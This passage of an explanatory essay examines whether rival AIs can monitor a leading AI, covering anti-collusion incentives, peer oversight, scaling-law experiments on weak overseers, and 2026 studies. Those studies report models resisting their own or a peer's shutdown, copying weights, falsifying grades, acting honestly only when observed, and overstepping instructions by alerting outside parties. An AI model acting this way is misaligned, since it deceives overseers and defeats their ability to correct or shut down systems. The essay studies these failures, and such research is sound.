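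The less likely a plot is to be exposed, the more severe the penalty has to be to deter it. If a successful plot is worth 10 to each AI and the chance of exposure is 65%, any penalty above about 5.4 is enough. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 90.

Competition authorities try to make informing more attractive. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. The manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AIs. The first AI to report a plot would get full immunity and keep or improve its share of resources, and those that reported later would get less.

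Suppose each of two colluding AIs gains 10 if both stay silent, loses 20 if it is silent and the other reports, and gets 5 whenever it reports. An AI does better by staying silent only if it is more than 83% sure that its partner will too. With nine partners who decide independently, it has to be about 98% sure that each one will stay silent. A small reward for informing can therefore break up a large conspiracy, provided the members cannot predict one another well.

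Copies of an AI can know that they will all act alike, so each has only two outcomes to compare. If all stay silent, each gets 10, and if all report, each gets at most 5. Each copy therefore stays silent unless overseers offer a reward larger than the whole profit of the plot. Rewards that large give AIs a reason to start plots just to report them. Idowu and colleagues warn that a group could take turns reporting, with one member collecting immunity and a reward each time.

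### Other lessons from cartels

Punishing an AI is harder than fining a company. Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering its reward during training, taking away tools or communication channels, or barring it from a platform as the World Bank bars corrupt contractors. They describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. When the experimenters penalized any program whose price rose above the market average, collusion fell, and with a large enough penalty it almost disappeared. But the experimenters could write the penalty into the programs' learning rule, which nobody could do to a powerful AI that controlled its own training.

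Punishment also has to keep applying to the offender. A developer whose "Model A" had lost its licence could change 1% of the model's parameters and release it as "Model A.1". Brin's licences face another form of this difficulty, and Idowu and colleagues know of no accepted rule for when a changed model becomes a new one.

They propose several sorts of informer. Some would be ordinary participants who earn a bounty for a confirmed report. Others would only observe and have no stake in the business they watched. Still others would deliberately disturb the market to see whether suspicious cooperation continued. All of them can make mistakes. An AI might also falsely accuse a competitor to get it barred, or stay silent because it expects the others to retaliate.

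False alarms could overwhelm a large system. Suppose fifty AIs work together on 1,000 tasks and collude on ten of them. Each reports real collusion 10% of the time and wrongly reports honest work 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a single report raises an alarm, overseers will catch practically all ten plots but will also investigate about 390 honest tasks. If they wait for three reports, they will catch 89% of the plots, and about two in five alarms will be genuine, but two AIs with good evidence will not be able to raise an alarm on their own.

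Overseers can supplement reports with random inspections. If they examine 5% of all dealings, a pair of AIs that colludes fifty times has only about an 8% chance of never being inspected while colluding. But inspectors may still fail to recognize collusion when they see it. AIs trained on similar data may act alike without any agreement, and AIs that have learned to collude may have no internal record of a plan they could confess to. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary sentences.

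Idowu and colleagues also propose separating roles, so that the team that trains an AI to perform well doesn't decide what counts as collusion. They would rotate AIs and their overseers too, as some agencies move staff around before regulators start to think like the industry they regulate. Rotation gives conspirators less time to establish trust, but an overseer may leave just as it has learned what normal behaviour looks like.

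These measures mainly help monitors see misconduct and give them a reason to report it. Most assume that a regulator has the power to act on the report. Governments have that power over truck makers, and a platform has it over the agents it hosts, but both may lack it over an AI that has become far more capable than its rivals.

### Giving several AIs the power to prevent harm

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, ask how to divide control so that several AIs can each prevent a disaster. They treat a joint decision as a series of steps that may end in harm, with at most one agent controlling each step. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A process ensures peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each possible harmful outcome.

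Their example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of two lakes. Factories 1 and 4 choose between lakes A and B, factories 2 and 5 between B and C, and factories 3 and 6 between A and C. They act in numerical order, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories on its shore use it. If one AI runs every factory, it can always spread the waste evenly, so it is responsible if any fish die. The process therefore has one-oversight.

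Now suppose an AI called Red runs factories 1 and 4, Amber runs 2 and 5, and Green runs 3 and 6. After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive four loads and the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads, another has one and the third has none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger, and its fish die only if both remaining factories on its shore use it. Different AIs run those two factories, and either can save the fish by choosing the other lake.

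So whenever fish die, two AIs could each have prevented it, which means the process has two-oversight. The same is true if one AI runs the first three factories and another runs the last three. Mohsen and Naumov prove in general that if any division of control ensures k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding one. Adding a hundred AIs to a decision therefore cannot raise the level of oversight above what its steps allow, although it may greatly improve the chance that somebody informs on the others.

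Two-oversight protects against one rogue AI but not against two that collude. Red and Green together run all four factories on lake A, so they can kill its fish and Amber cannot stop them. Protecting against two colluding AIs would require three-oversight, which the decision may not allow.

The definition covers what an agent could do, not whether it would want to do it or be clever enough to find the right move. A beginner can have a winning position against a chess grandmaster and still lose. An AI that improves itself may also find moves that nobody listed when they divided up control, such as quickly building another factory. Peer oversight makes sense for running a power grid or approving a drug, where people know the steps in advance, but it offers much less protection against a runaway winner that can change the steps.

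### Whether superintelligences would make a deal anyway

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky made two claims that count against all these designs. First, he extended his argument about paperclips and staples to twenty superintelligences with different goals, and added that people could not join the bargain because they could not understand the AIs' code well enough. Second, he thought AIs able to reason about one another's code could behave as a single agent, even while people believed they were playing the AIs off against each other.

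In one of his examples, AIs could collude despite Drexler's limits on memory and communication. An AI that designs a machine could hide in the plans a program that will later take control and share what it gains with the AI that checked them. The checker only has to approve the plans, and it needs no private channel or later favour because its reward is already built into them.

More critics would make this harder. The designer would have to offer each of them something, and any critic that preferred a reward for reporting could use the hidden program as excellent evidence. But rewards worked in the earlier example because an AI could not be 83% sure of its partner. If superintelligences can predict one another's decisions from their code, they can be that sure even when they have different developers. They would then behave like copies when deciding whether to report, and fifty critics might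 be no more likely than one to produce an informer.

Drexler would also give the AIs conflicting aims. This fully prevents a deal only if the aims are exact opposites. Suppose two AIs can either expose each other, after which people shut both down, or stay silent and toss a coin for control of the world. If each values its own victory at 1 and everything else at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and shutdown is worth 0, so they stay silent. If each also values the other's victory at −1, the coin toss is worth 0 too, and even a small reward for informing would be enough to make each expose the other. Yudkowsky accepted that two such AIs might betray each other, but doubted that developers could control an AI's goals precisely enough to build them.

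In 2022, Drexler complained to other researchers that belief in inevitable collusion had kept people from studying a promising approach, though nobody had argued for that belief explicitly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could formally prove it, since some set of superintelligences would surely fail to cooperate. But he thought it presumptuous to expect that beings much cleverer than their designers would miss a deal that benefited them all. Neither man could test his view on a superintelligence, but Drexler's conditions include factors that experimenters can vary in weaker systems. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and they used different algorithms.

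Yudkowsky also objected to making AIs watch one another because a good monitor has to think about deception and how other minds work, and it would need the same skills to deceive people. He would rather have one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds. Such an AI would be useless for monitoring a rival, so only a project that doesn't need monitors could use this safeguard.

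A middle position is that AIs would cooperate imperfectly with one another, but still much better than with people. They might exchange detailed concepts directly instead of putting them into words, and agree in seconds on a contract that would take human lawyers weeks. People might then be in a position like that of cats, which get food and veterinary care from people but have no say when people agree among themselves to neuter them. AIs near human level would probably find it difficult to merge their aims, so people might have some time to bargain. Drexler's safeguards could extend that time if developers were willing to pay for them, though software companies often neglect basic security until they are forced to improve it.

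The human institutions that Brin and the Foresight authors admire may also work less well than they assume. American checks and balances depend on politicians finding it hard to collude, and the system settled into two parties long ago. A world of many AIs might likewise settle into two blocs, and secret agreements are easiest to reach between two. The same institutions have worked better in some countries than in others, so designers would need to know which conditions made them succeed before copying them for AIs.

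### What competition needs

Some of those conditions appear in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a June 2026 position paper by Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues. They call an AI solipsistic if its developers train it as though the world would not react to what it does. They imagine three reservation services whose AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Every AI has done what its owner asked, but by the end of the evening many tables in the fully booked restaurants are empty and hundreds of people have nowhere to eat.

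Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process through which people and AIs settle on one arrangement out of many possible ones. They argue that competition will not produce good arrangements by itself. Like Millidge, they think partners have to meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They add that partners have to be identifiable and that competition has to eliminate cheats before they do too much damage. Today's AIs often deal anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or operate through companies that hide who is responsible. Pricing agents built on language models have already raised prices in simulated markets without being told to collude.

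This supports Brin's demand for identifiable AIs and common rules, and it weakens any hope that rivalry alone would be enough. Trivedi and colleagues do not conclude that a single well-behaved AI would be safer. If its goals were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it, and it would still have to deal with people and institutions that its training had ignored.

Their argument is weakest where one AI is far ahead. They expect an AI that exploits others' habits to defeat itself, because the others will change those habits. An exploited restaurant, for example, can start requiring deposits within a week. But the paper notes that developers can change an AI in days, while laws and customs take months or years to change, so a fast enough AI could take what it wanted before anyone adapted. The case against solipsistic training rests on theory and examples from current systems, and it applies best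 to AIs of similar strength.

Rough parity matters to every design here. Suppose each of ten rivals has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting a leader's misconduct when all are equally able, and this chance halves each time the leader's advantage doubles. At parity, the chance that at least one rival reports it is 65%. When the leader is eight times as able as the rest, that chance falls to 12%, and having fifty rivals would raise it only to 47%. The halving is an assumption, but with any similar decline, monitors would have to act early.

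Drexler therefore proposes using AIs that people can still control to prepare for the ones they can't. These AIs would plan attacks and defences in simulation, then help build the defences. The defenders would move first and could acquire enormous resources before a hostile AI existed, so that AI could achieve little, whatever it planned. Yudkowsky granted that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what those AIs could do that would protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Getting permission for a new power line usually takes longer than that, and if Yudkowsky is right about the interval, Drexler's defenders would have to design, build and install their defences within those six months.

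## An experiment on overseers weaker than the system they watch

Whether rivals can restrain a leader depends partly on how quickly a monitor's chance of success falls as the leader pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play games against one another. In each game, one side, called Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the other, the typically less capable Guard, tries to stop it.

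Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. An early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who worked through difficult tasks with an unreliable chatbot did much better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Houdini is a closer match for a leader that wants its rivals not to interfere, because it plays against its overseer, while the chatbot only made mistakes.

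### Ratings and gaps

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turn a record of wins and losses into one number per player. If a player's rating is d points below an opponent's, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

This gives the weaker player a 50% chance when the ratings are equal, 36% at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. Once the gap is large, every further 120 points or so halves that chance.

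Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then calculated separate ratings for how well each model played each game as Guard and as Houdini. The formula applies to the game ratings, so a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't always leave the Guard with a 9% chance of winning. Suppose the game favours neither side. If each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill at the game, the gap in the game is 200 points and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If each adds two points, the gap is 800 and the Guard wins about 1% of the time.

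Being cleverer also doesn't always make a player better at a game. Toddlers cannot play legal chess moves, so a slightly cleverer toddler loses just as often. Perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw against each other, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues therefore expected skill at a game to stay flat at low levels of general ability, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again at high levels.

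They checked this with a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed all three stretches. On the upper stretch the first player kept its advantage, because an opponent in a lost position cannot win, however intelligent it is. Rivals would ideally use arrangements of this kind to restrain a leader, but they would first have to find them.

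### The four games

The main experiment used about fifteen models, with general ratings from 1103 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Mafia is a party game. Five Guards play the villagers and Houdini plays the one Mafia member, but the villagers don't know which player is Houdini. Each night Houdini eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. The villagers win if they vote out Houdini, and Houdini wins if only one villager is left.

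In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a Guard judges which answer is correct. The set-up follows *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which reported some evidence that weak judges become more accurate as the debaters become more capable.

In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a correct program so that it still passes its existing tests but fails on one particular input. The Guard reads the program five times and decides by majority vote whether it contains a hidden flaw.

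Wargames is a story in which a fictional company's AI tries to escape and a monitoring AI tries to stop it. The story has five turns, each representing a month. A third model narrates events and decides at the end whether the company's AI escaped.

| Game | Guards, as general ability rises | Houdinis, as general ability rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improve | Hardly change | 51.7% |
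| Mafia | Improve faster than Houdinis | Improve | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hardly change | Improve | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Hardly change | 9.4% |

These success rates come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gave 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames. The rates in both versions are estimates. The strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that the lines did not flatten out. They also let the Guards divide the gap into several smaller steps wherever that helped.

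A judge in Debate who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the estimate of 51.7% is barely better than chance. Villagers in Mafia who drew lots to decide whom to vote out would catch Houdini between 38% and 47% of the time, depending on whether the game starts with a day or a night. The estimate of 13.5% would therefore mean that discussion with a much stronger player left the villagers worse off than if they had ignored everything it said. That is possible, but the straight line may also exaggerate the decline. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post about the work, puts the chance of success near zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, even though random guessing in Debate would still succeed half the time.

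The estimate for Backdoor Code relies heavily on extrapolation. Even the strongest Houdinis tested won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did better because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Guards caught working flaws from strong and weak models about equally often. The scoring also counts only the flaws that Guards miss, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would never lose. A rival AI that constantly accused the leader would also never miss a real offense, but its warnings would be ignored.

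Guards succeeded least often in Wargames, although stronger Houdinis were hardly better at escaping than weak ones. If that is right, most of the Guards' difficulty came from the game itself and would have existed without any gap in capability. Engels and colleagues tried to make escape harder, for instance by telling the narrator to be strict, but the results barely changed. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the escape rate, since describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

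For rivals, the slopes probably matter more than the four percentages. In a task like Debate, a follower that keeps improving can keep judging the leader even if the leader improves faster. Backdoor Code is much less favourable to the follower, because a better Guard gains almost nothing while a better Houdini gains a lot. Much of what a leading laboratory's AI produces is code, so a monitor would often face a task like Backdoor Code.

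### Overseeing in steps

A weak overseer might do better by working through intermediate systems than by overseeing the strongest one directly. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If that goes well, people trust the second system and use it to oversee a third, and so on up to the target. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

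Whether splitting the gap into steps helps depends on the overseer's built-in advantage, which is how many points better it would do than a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose the advantage is 400 points, the total gap is also 400, and both sides gain one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability. In a single step, the advantage and the gap cancel out, so the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each gap is 200 points and the advantage is still 400, so the overseer is 200 points ahead each time. It wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time.

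| Steps | Advantage 400, gap 400 | Advantage 400, gap 800 | No advantage, gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Two | 58% | 25% | 6% |
| Three | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| Four | 52% | 33% | 2% |

With the smaller gap, a third step does more harm than good. With the larger one, four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, a big improvement but still a poor result. Without a built-in advantage, the overseer is the weaker player at every step, so each extra step gives it another chance to lose. Even with an advantage, a second step helps at a gap of 400 points only if the advantage is more than about 174 points.

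When the game strongly favours the overseer, longer chains become worthwhile. For a gap of 1,500 points, Engels and colleagues calculate that about nine steps would then be best. They also report that a larger general gap can make oversight easier if the target's skill at the game stays the same. In that case, the game must favour Guards more than it seemed to, so there is room for more steps.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, and the experiment tested only single steps. Engels and colleagues accept that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink. If the same weakness decided both steps of the two-step example, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of success would be 76% instead of 58%. But the first step might only appear to succeed, and people would then rely on a second overseer with a hidden fault to judge a stronger system.

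Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper from the UK AI Security Institute that gives reasons to worry about such hidden faults. According to the paper, errors made by AIs doing safety research will probably be harder to find than those of human researchers, because AIs make mistakes that people don't anticipate, their outputs are more similar to one another, and training rewards them for work that people approve of.

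Nested oversight also suits a single developer better than a group of rivals. A developer can finish checking one system before it builds the next, but rivals have no way to make the leader wait. The third-best laboratory's AI might be able to check the second-best laboratory's AI, which could then be used to check the leader's. But the second-best laboratory has its own interests, and it could still make a private deal with the leader even if its AI passed inspection.

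### How often a monitor has to succeed

Engels and colleagues compare these rates with the limits that regulators set for other dangerous technologies. American nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need a game rating 1,600 points above Houdini's to fail only once in 10,000 games.

The games are also short, whereas monitoring a leader might go on for years. If a single failure, such as an escape, is irreversible and oversight has a 1% chance of failing each month, the chance of avoiding failure falls to half after 69 months. But repetition helps a monitor if the leader has to keep hiding the same thing. A monitor with only a 9% chance of noticing it at each look has a 53% chance of noticing it at least once in eight independent looks. A leader would have to conceal its growing ability for months, so rivals would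 get many chances to detect it.

Eight monitors that each look once would also have a 53% chance between them, if they were independent. This is the strongest reason not to apply the one-on-one figures directly to a group of rivals. The five villagers in Mafia did share their suspicions, but the experiment didn't mix models of different abilities on the same side.

There is good evidence that language models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if both were generally accurate, or if they shared a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Improving the followers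 so that they can keep up with the leader may therefore make them less independent as a group of monitors.

If all the followers shared a blind spot, adding more of them would not help, just as voting would not help Waser's AIs if they all had the same fault. Shared blind spots would be less likely if the followers had access to different kinds of evidence. For instance, a follower that could see the leader's electricity use might notice something that followers reading its code would miss.

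### Newer tests of weak judges and monitors

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and pooling. They asked 507 people and several language models to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about them. They arranged for about half the judges to start from a mistaken general belief. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, but accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

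Weaker AI judges mostly gained little accuracy from debate. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. This makes it harder to interpret the encouraging result for Debate from Engels and colleagues, that more capable judges decide more accurately. Those judges may know more answers before the debate begins. To show that debate helps a weak overseer, an experiment has to compare the overseer's judgments before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did.

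Pooling helped people too. A weighted vote, in which some judges counted for more than others, raised human accuracy from 46% to 65%. No method of voting or discussion produced a significant gain for panels of AI judges, even when Carro and colleagues added more judges. In panels without diversity, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Rivals that pool their findings would therefore do well to use different models and record each one's verdict before any discussion.

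These results suggest that people could play a larger role in mutual monitoring than AI's speed might seem to allow. But they come from short arguments about questions with known answers, and the debaters were not superhuman. As the leading AI's work gets harder to follow, human judges may lose any advantage they have.

A monitor's general ability may also matter less than whether it knows what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models on a signal that a 20-line program could detect every time. When the signal was clearest, the models were right 61% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although with nine models only a strong relationship would have shown up. When told what to compare, the models scored at least 99.7%. A follower with a good list of warning signs might therefore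 detect more than a much cleverer monitor without one. The list helps only with dangers somebody has already thought of, and a leader far ahead of its rivals might pose others.

An overseer must do more than detect misconduct. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate over a used car. The asking price was $12,600, and only the seller knew that the car might soon need a new transmission costing about $6,000. The experimenters told the seller to hide this. In some trials, a very small model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment.

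The warnings made buyers walk away more often, so a weak monitor with privileged access could be useful against a far larger model. But less capable buyers often could not turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some still accepted a bad deal after hearing that the seller was hiding something. Telling the seller about the monitor changed its behaviour but did not end the concealment. Coffey and colleagues checked a sample of 60 warnings to see whether they were genuine, but that check does not measure how much concealment the monitor missed.

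The buyer could always refuse the car, but rivals of a leading AI might have no such option. A warning would help them little unless they had prepared a response simple enough to carry out against a cleverer opponent. Cutting off the leading AI's chip supply is a better candidate than trying to outnegotiate it. The small monitor in the car sale also had no reason to protect the seller, whereas an AI monitoring another AI might be unwilling to report it.

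## The peer-preservation experiments of 2026

Mutual monitoring would often require more of an AI than the car sale did, because the AI's report might lead people to retrain or shut down another AI. Several experiments in 2026 tested how language models behave when an honest report has such consequences. Many of the models gave false reports or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the other AI.

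### When an honest report shuts down another AI

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz presented *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They use "peer-preservation" to mean one model acting to protect another. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

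In each of six scenarios, the tested model works for a fictional AI company and either grades another AI's work or manages the server that holds the other AI's weights. If it follows its instructions, the other AI will be lost. In one scenario, it has to summarize a year of financial results and grade the other AI from A to C under the company's guidelines. The results show steady losses, so the honest grade is C, which leads to the other AI's shutdown.

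The researchers looked for four kinds of misconduct: misreporting results, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving honestly only under observation, and copying the other AI's weights to another server. They also varied the two AIs' history, using a record of past work that gave their relationship a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model found this record in a company file or in its own stored memory. In further runs, the model itself faced shutdown, with or without another AI involved.

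All eight models protected the other AI to some extent, even when they recognized it as uncooperative, and they did so more often when it had been a good partner. Kahn (2026) reported some of the highest rates in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time on average when it knew of another AI, compared with 1% when it did not. The 99.7% and 97% come from the conditions that produced the most misconduct, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical model would misbehave in a typical case.

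Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. For mutual monitoring, this is a much milder failure than an inflated grade, because the overseer knows that no report has arrived and can ask a different monitor. An overseer who receives an inflated grade has no reason to ask again.

A smaller study at the same conference, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also found that models behave differently when another AI is present. Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. When the models evaluated themselves, mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the four models worked around the shutdown, some refused on principle, and some complied fully. The full compliance shows that a model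 can know about another AI and still do what its overseers ask.

### Staged scenes, wording and motives

Critics told Axios (*When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026) that the results might reflect how the researchers built the experiment. The models may have recognized that the company was fictional and played along. Potter and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by running the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use for real AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently there, although the scenarios were still invented. Axios pointed out in April that most examples of AI scheming came from laboratories, but this was before the Hugging Face incident in July.

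The wording of the instructions might also have produced the behaviour. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. Many of the prompts in those experiments stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Scheming fell almost to nothing without such language, which businesses rarely use in their prompts. Song replied that her team's prompts did not contain such language.

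Her reply does not address another problem, which is that the instructions may have been ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted its own shutdown. The model had put finishing its task first, and it stopped resisting once the prompt said that shutdown took priority. Telling the models in the peer-preservation scenarios that an accurate grade matters more than the other AI's survival would help to distinguish confusion from disobedience.

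People also disagree about the motive. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human writing to protect others, because people do. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought it more likely that "models are just doing weird things". Potter answered that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not an inner motive. Her team says the cause could be role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, or a real wish to preserve others.

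A false grade misleads the overseer whatever the model's motive, but the motive affects what the model would do in other situations. A model that is acting out a story about loyal colleagues might readily report a stranger. One that has learned to avoid harm too broadly might protect a stranger too, but it might also report an AI that was about to hurt people. The scenarios hardly tested whether a model would report a dangerous AI, such as one that planned to take over the company. The other AI's main fault was poor work, such as bad accounting, and in one set of questions, answers about the colour red stood in for harmful ones.

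### A replication

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later post on LessWrong, reports an independent attempt to replicate the experiments with five of the eight models. The attempt focused on the kinds of misconduct for which the original results were statistically significant. In most scenarios, models again protected good partners more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with nothing changed on their side, their results also differed from the ones they had published. Google may have altered the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% figure is a poor guide to the model's current behavior.

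The replicators then replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against the idea that the AIs were siding with one another against people. But a reviewer that protects humans and AIs alike from the consequences of a low score is still a poor source of honest reports.

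The models' written reasoning is some evidence that they did not misbehave out of simple confusion. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognized a conflict with the instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. But another language model classified the transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may not show what led to its choice.

Potter and colleagues tested several small or cheap models, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the behaviour might fade as models improve. Within one family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the replicators found less misconduct in larger models, though the decline was uneven. They suggest that larger models may have learned more from safety training or may be better at detecting tests. More reasoning reduced misconduct in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash.

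Training may also change the form of the misconduct without reducing it. The replicators tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three training stages, and its rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. Between the first stage and the last, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving honestly only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who checked only for copied weights would have concluded that the training had worked. This is one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

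### What a monitor expects its report to do

In most of these scenarios the tested model had other tools besides its report. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models whose only tool was the report. Each model acted as a judge and read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AIs, and others surveillance of citizens. The judge had to say only whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

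The researchers told each judge that developers would use transcripts marked "no" to train future models out of such behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then answered wrongly 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that a "yes" would discourage the behaviour, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer had not changed, so the judges' answers depended heavily on what they were told developers would do with them.

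Judges from other companies had far lower error rates, between about 1% and 14%. This does not show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about and searched less hard for subjects that might tempt the others. The result does suggest that a rival monitor that shares the leading AI's values might misreport that AI's conduct to protect those values, even if it has no loyalty to the AI itself.

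A stricter definition of following an instruction reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then failed to give a valid answer 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused. Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92.2% of the time. The researchers also tried the original question with a third option that let the judge decline. The Claude judges mostly chose it, but under the original consequence several still gave the wrong answer, up to 26.7% of the time.

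Overseers could also avoid telling a monitor what its report will lead to. When the researchers removed the sentence about training, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 27.8%. This may be practical for routine grading, but it would be hard to sustain between rivals, since an AI inspecting the most powerful system in the world can probably guess the purpose of the inspection.

Models can also report too readily. In another of the team's scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment from his investors. In some runs it helped him hide the payment. In one run it sent the evidence to a lawyer, and later warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues treat this as misconduct too, because the model could have been mistaken and its instructions did not authorize it to act this way. OpenAI's published rules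 forbid a model to appoint itself an enforcer of the law. An AI trained to follow such a rule may stay silent when used as a monitor, unless its developer also tells it what it may report and to whom.

The evidence is less clear on whether monitors favour text from their own model or its relatives. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge their own output more leniently. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own writing in the data it re-examined. It also describes a test of 20 AI judges on texts of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine were biased against it. Another study it cites found that judges scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. Choosing a monitor from a different developer therefore seems a sensible precaution, though it probably matters less than what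 the monitor knows about the consequences.

### Rules with a penalty behind them

Brin and Drexler both hoped to influence what AIs would be willing to do through the arrangements around them, for instance by rewarding informers. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested one such arrangement in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

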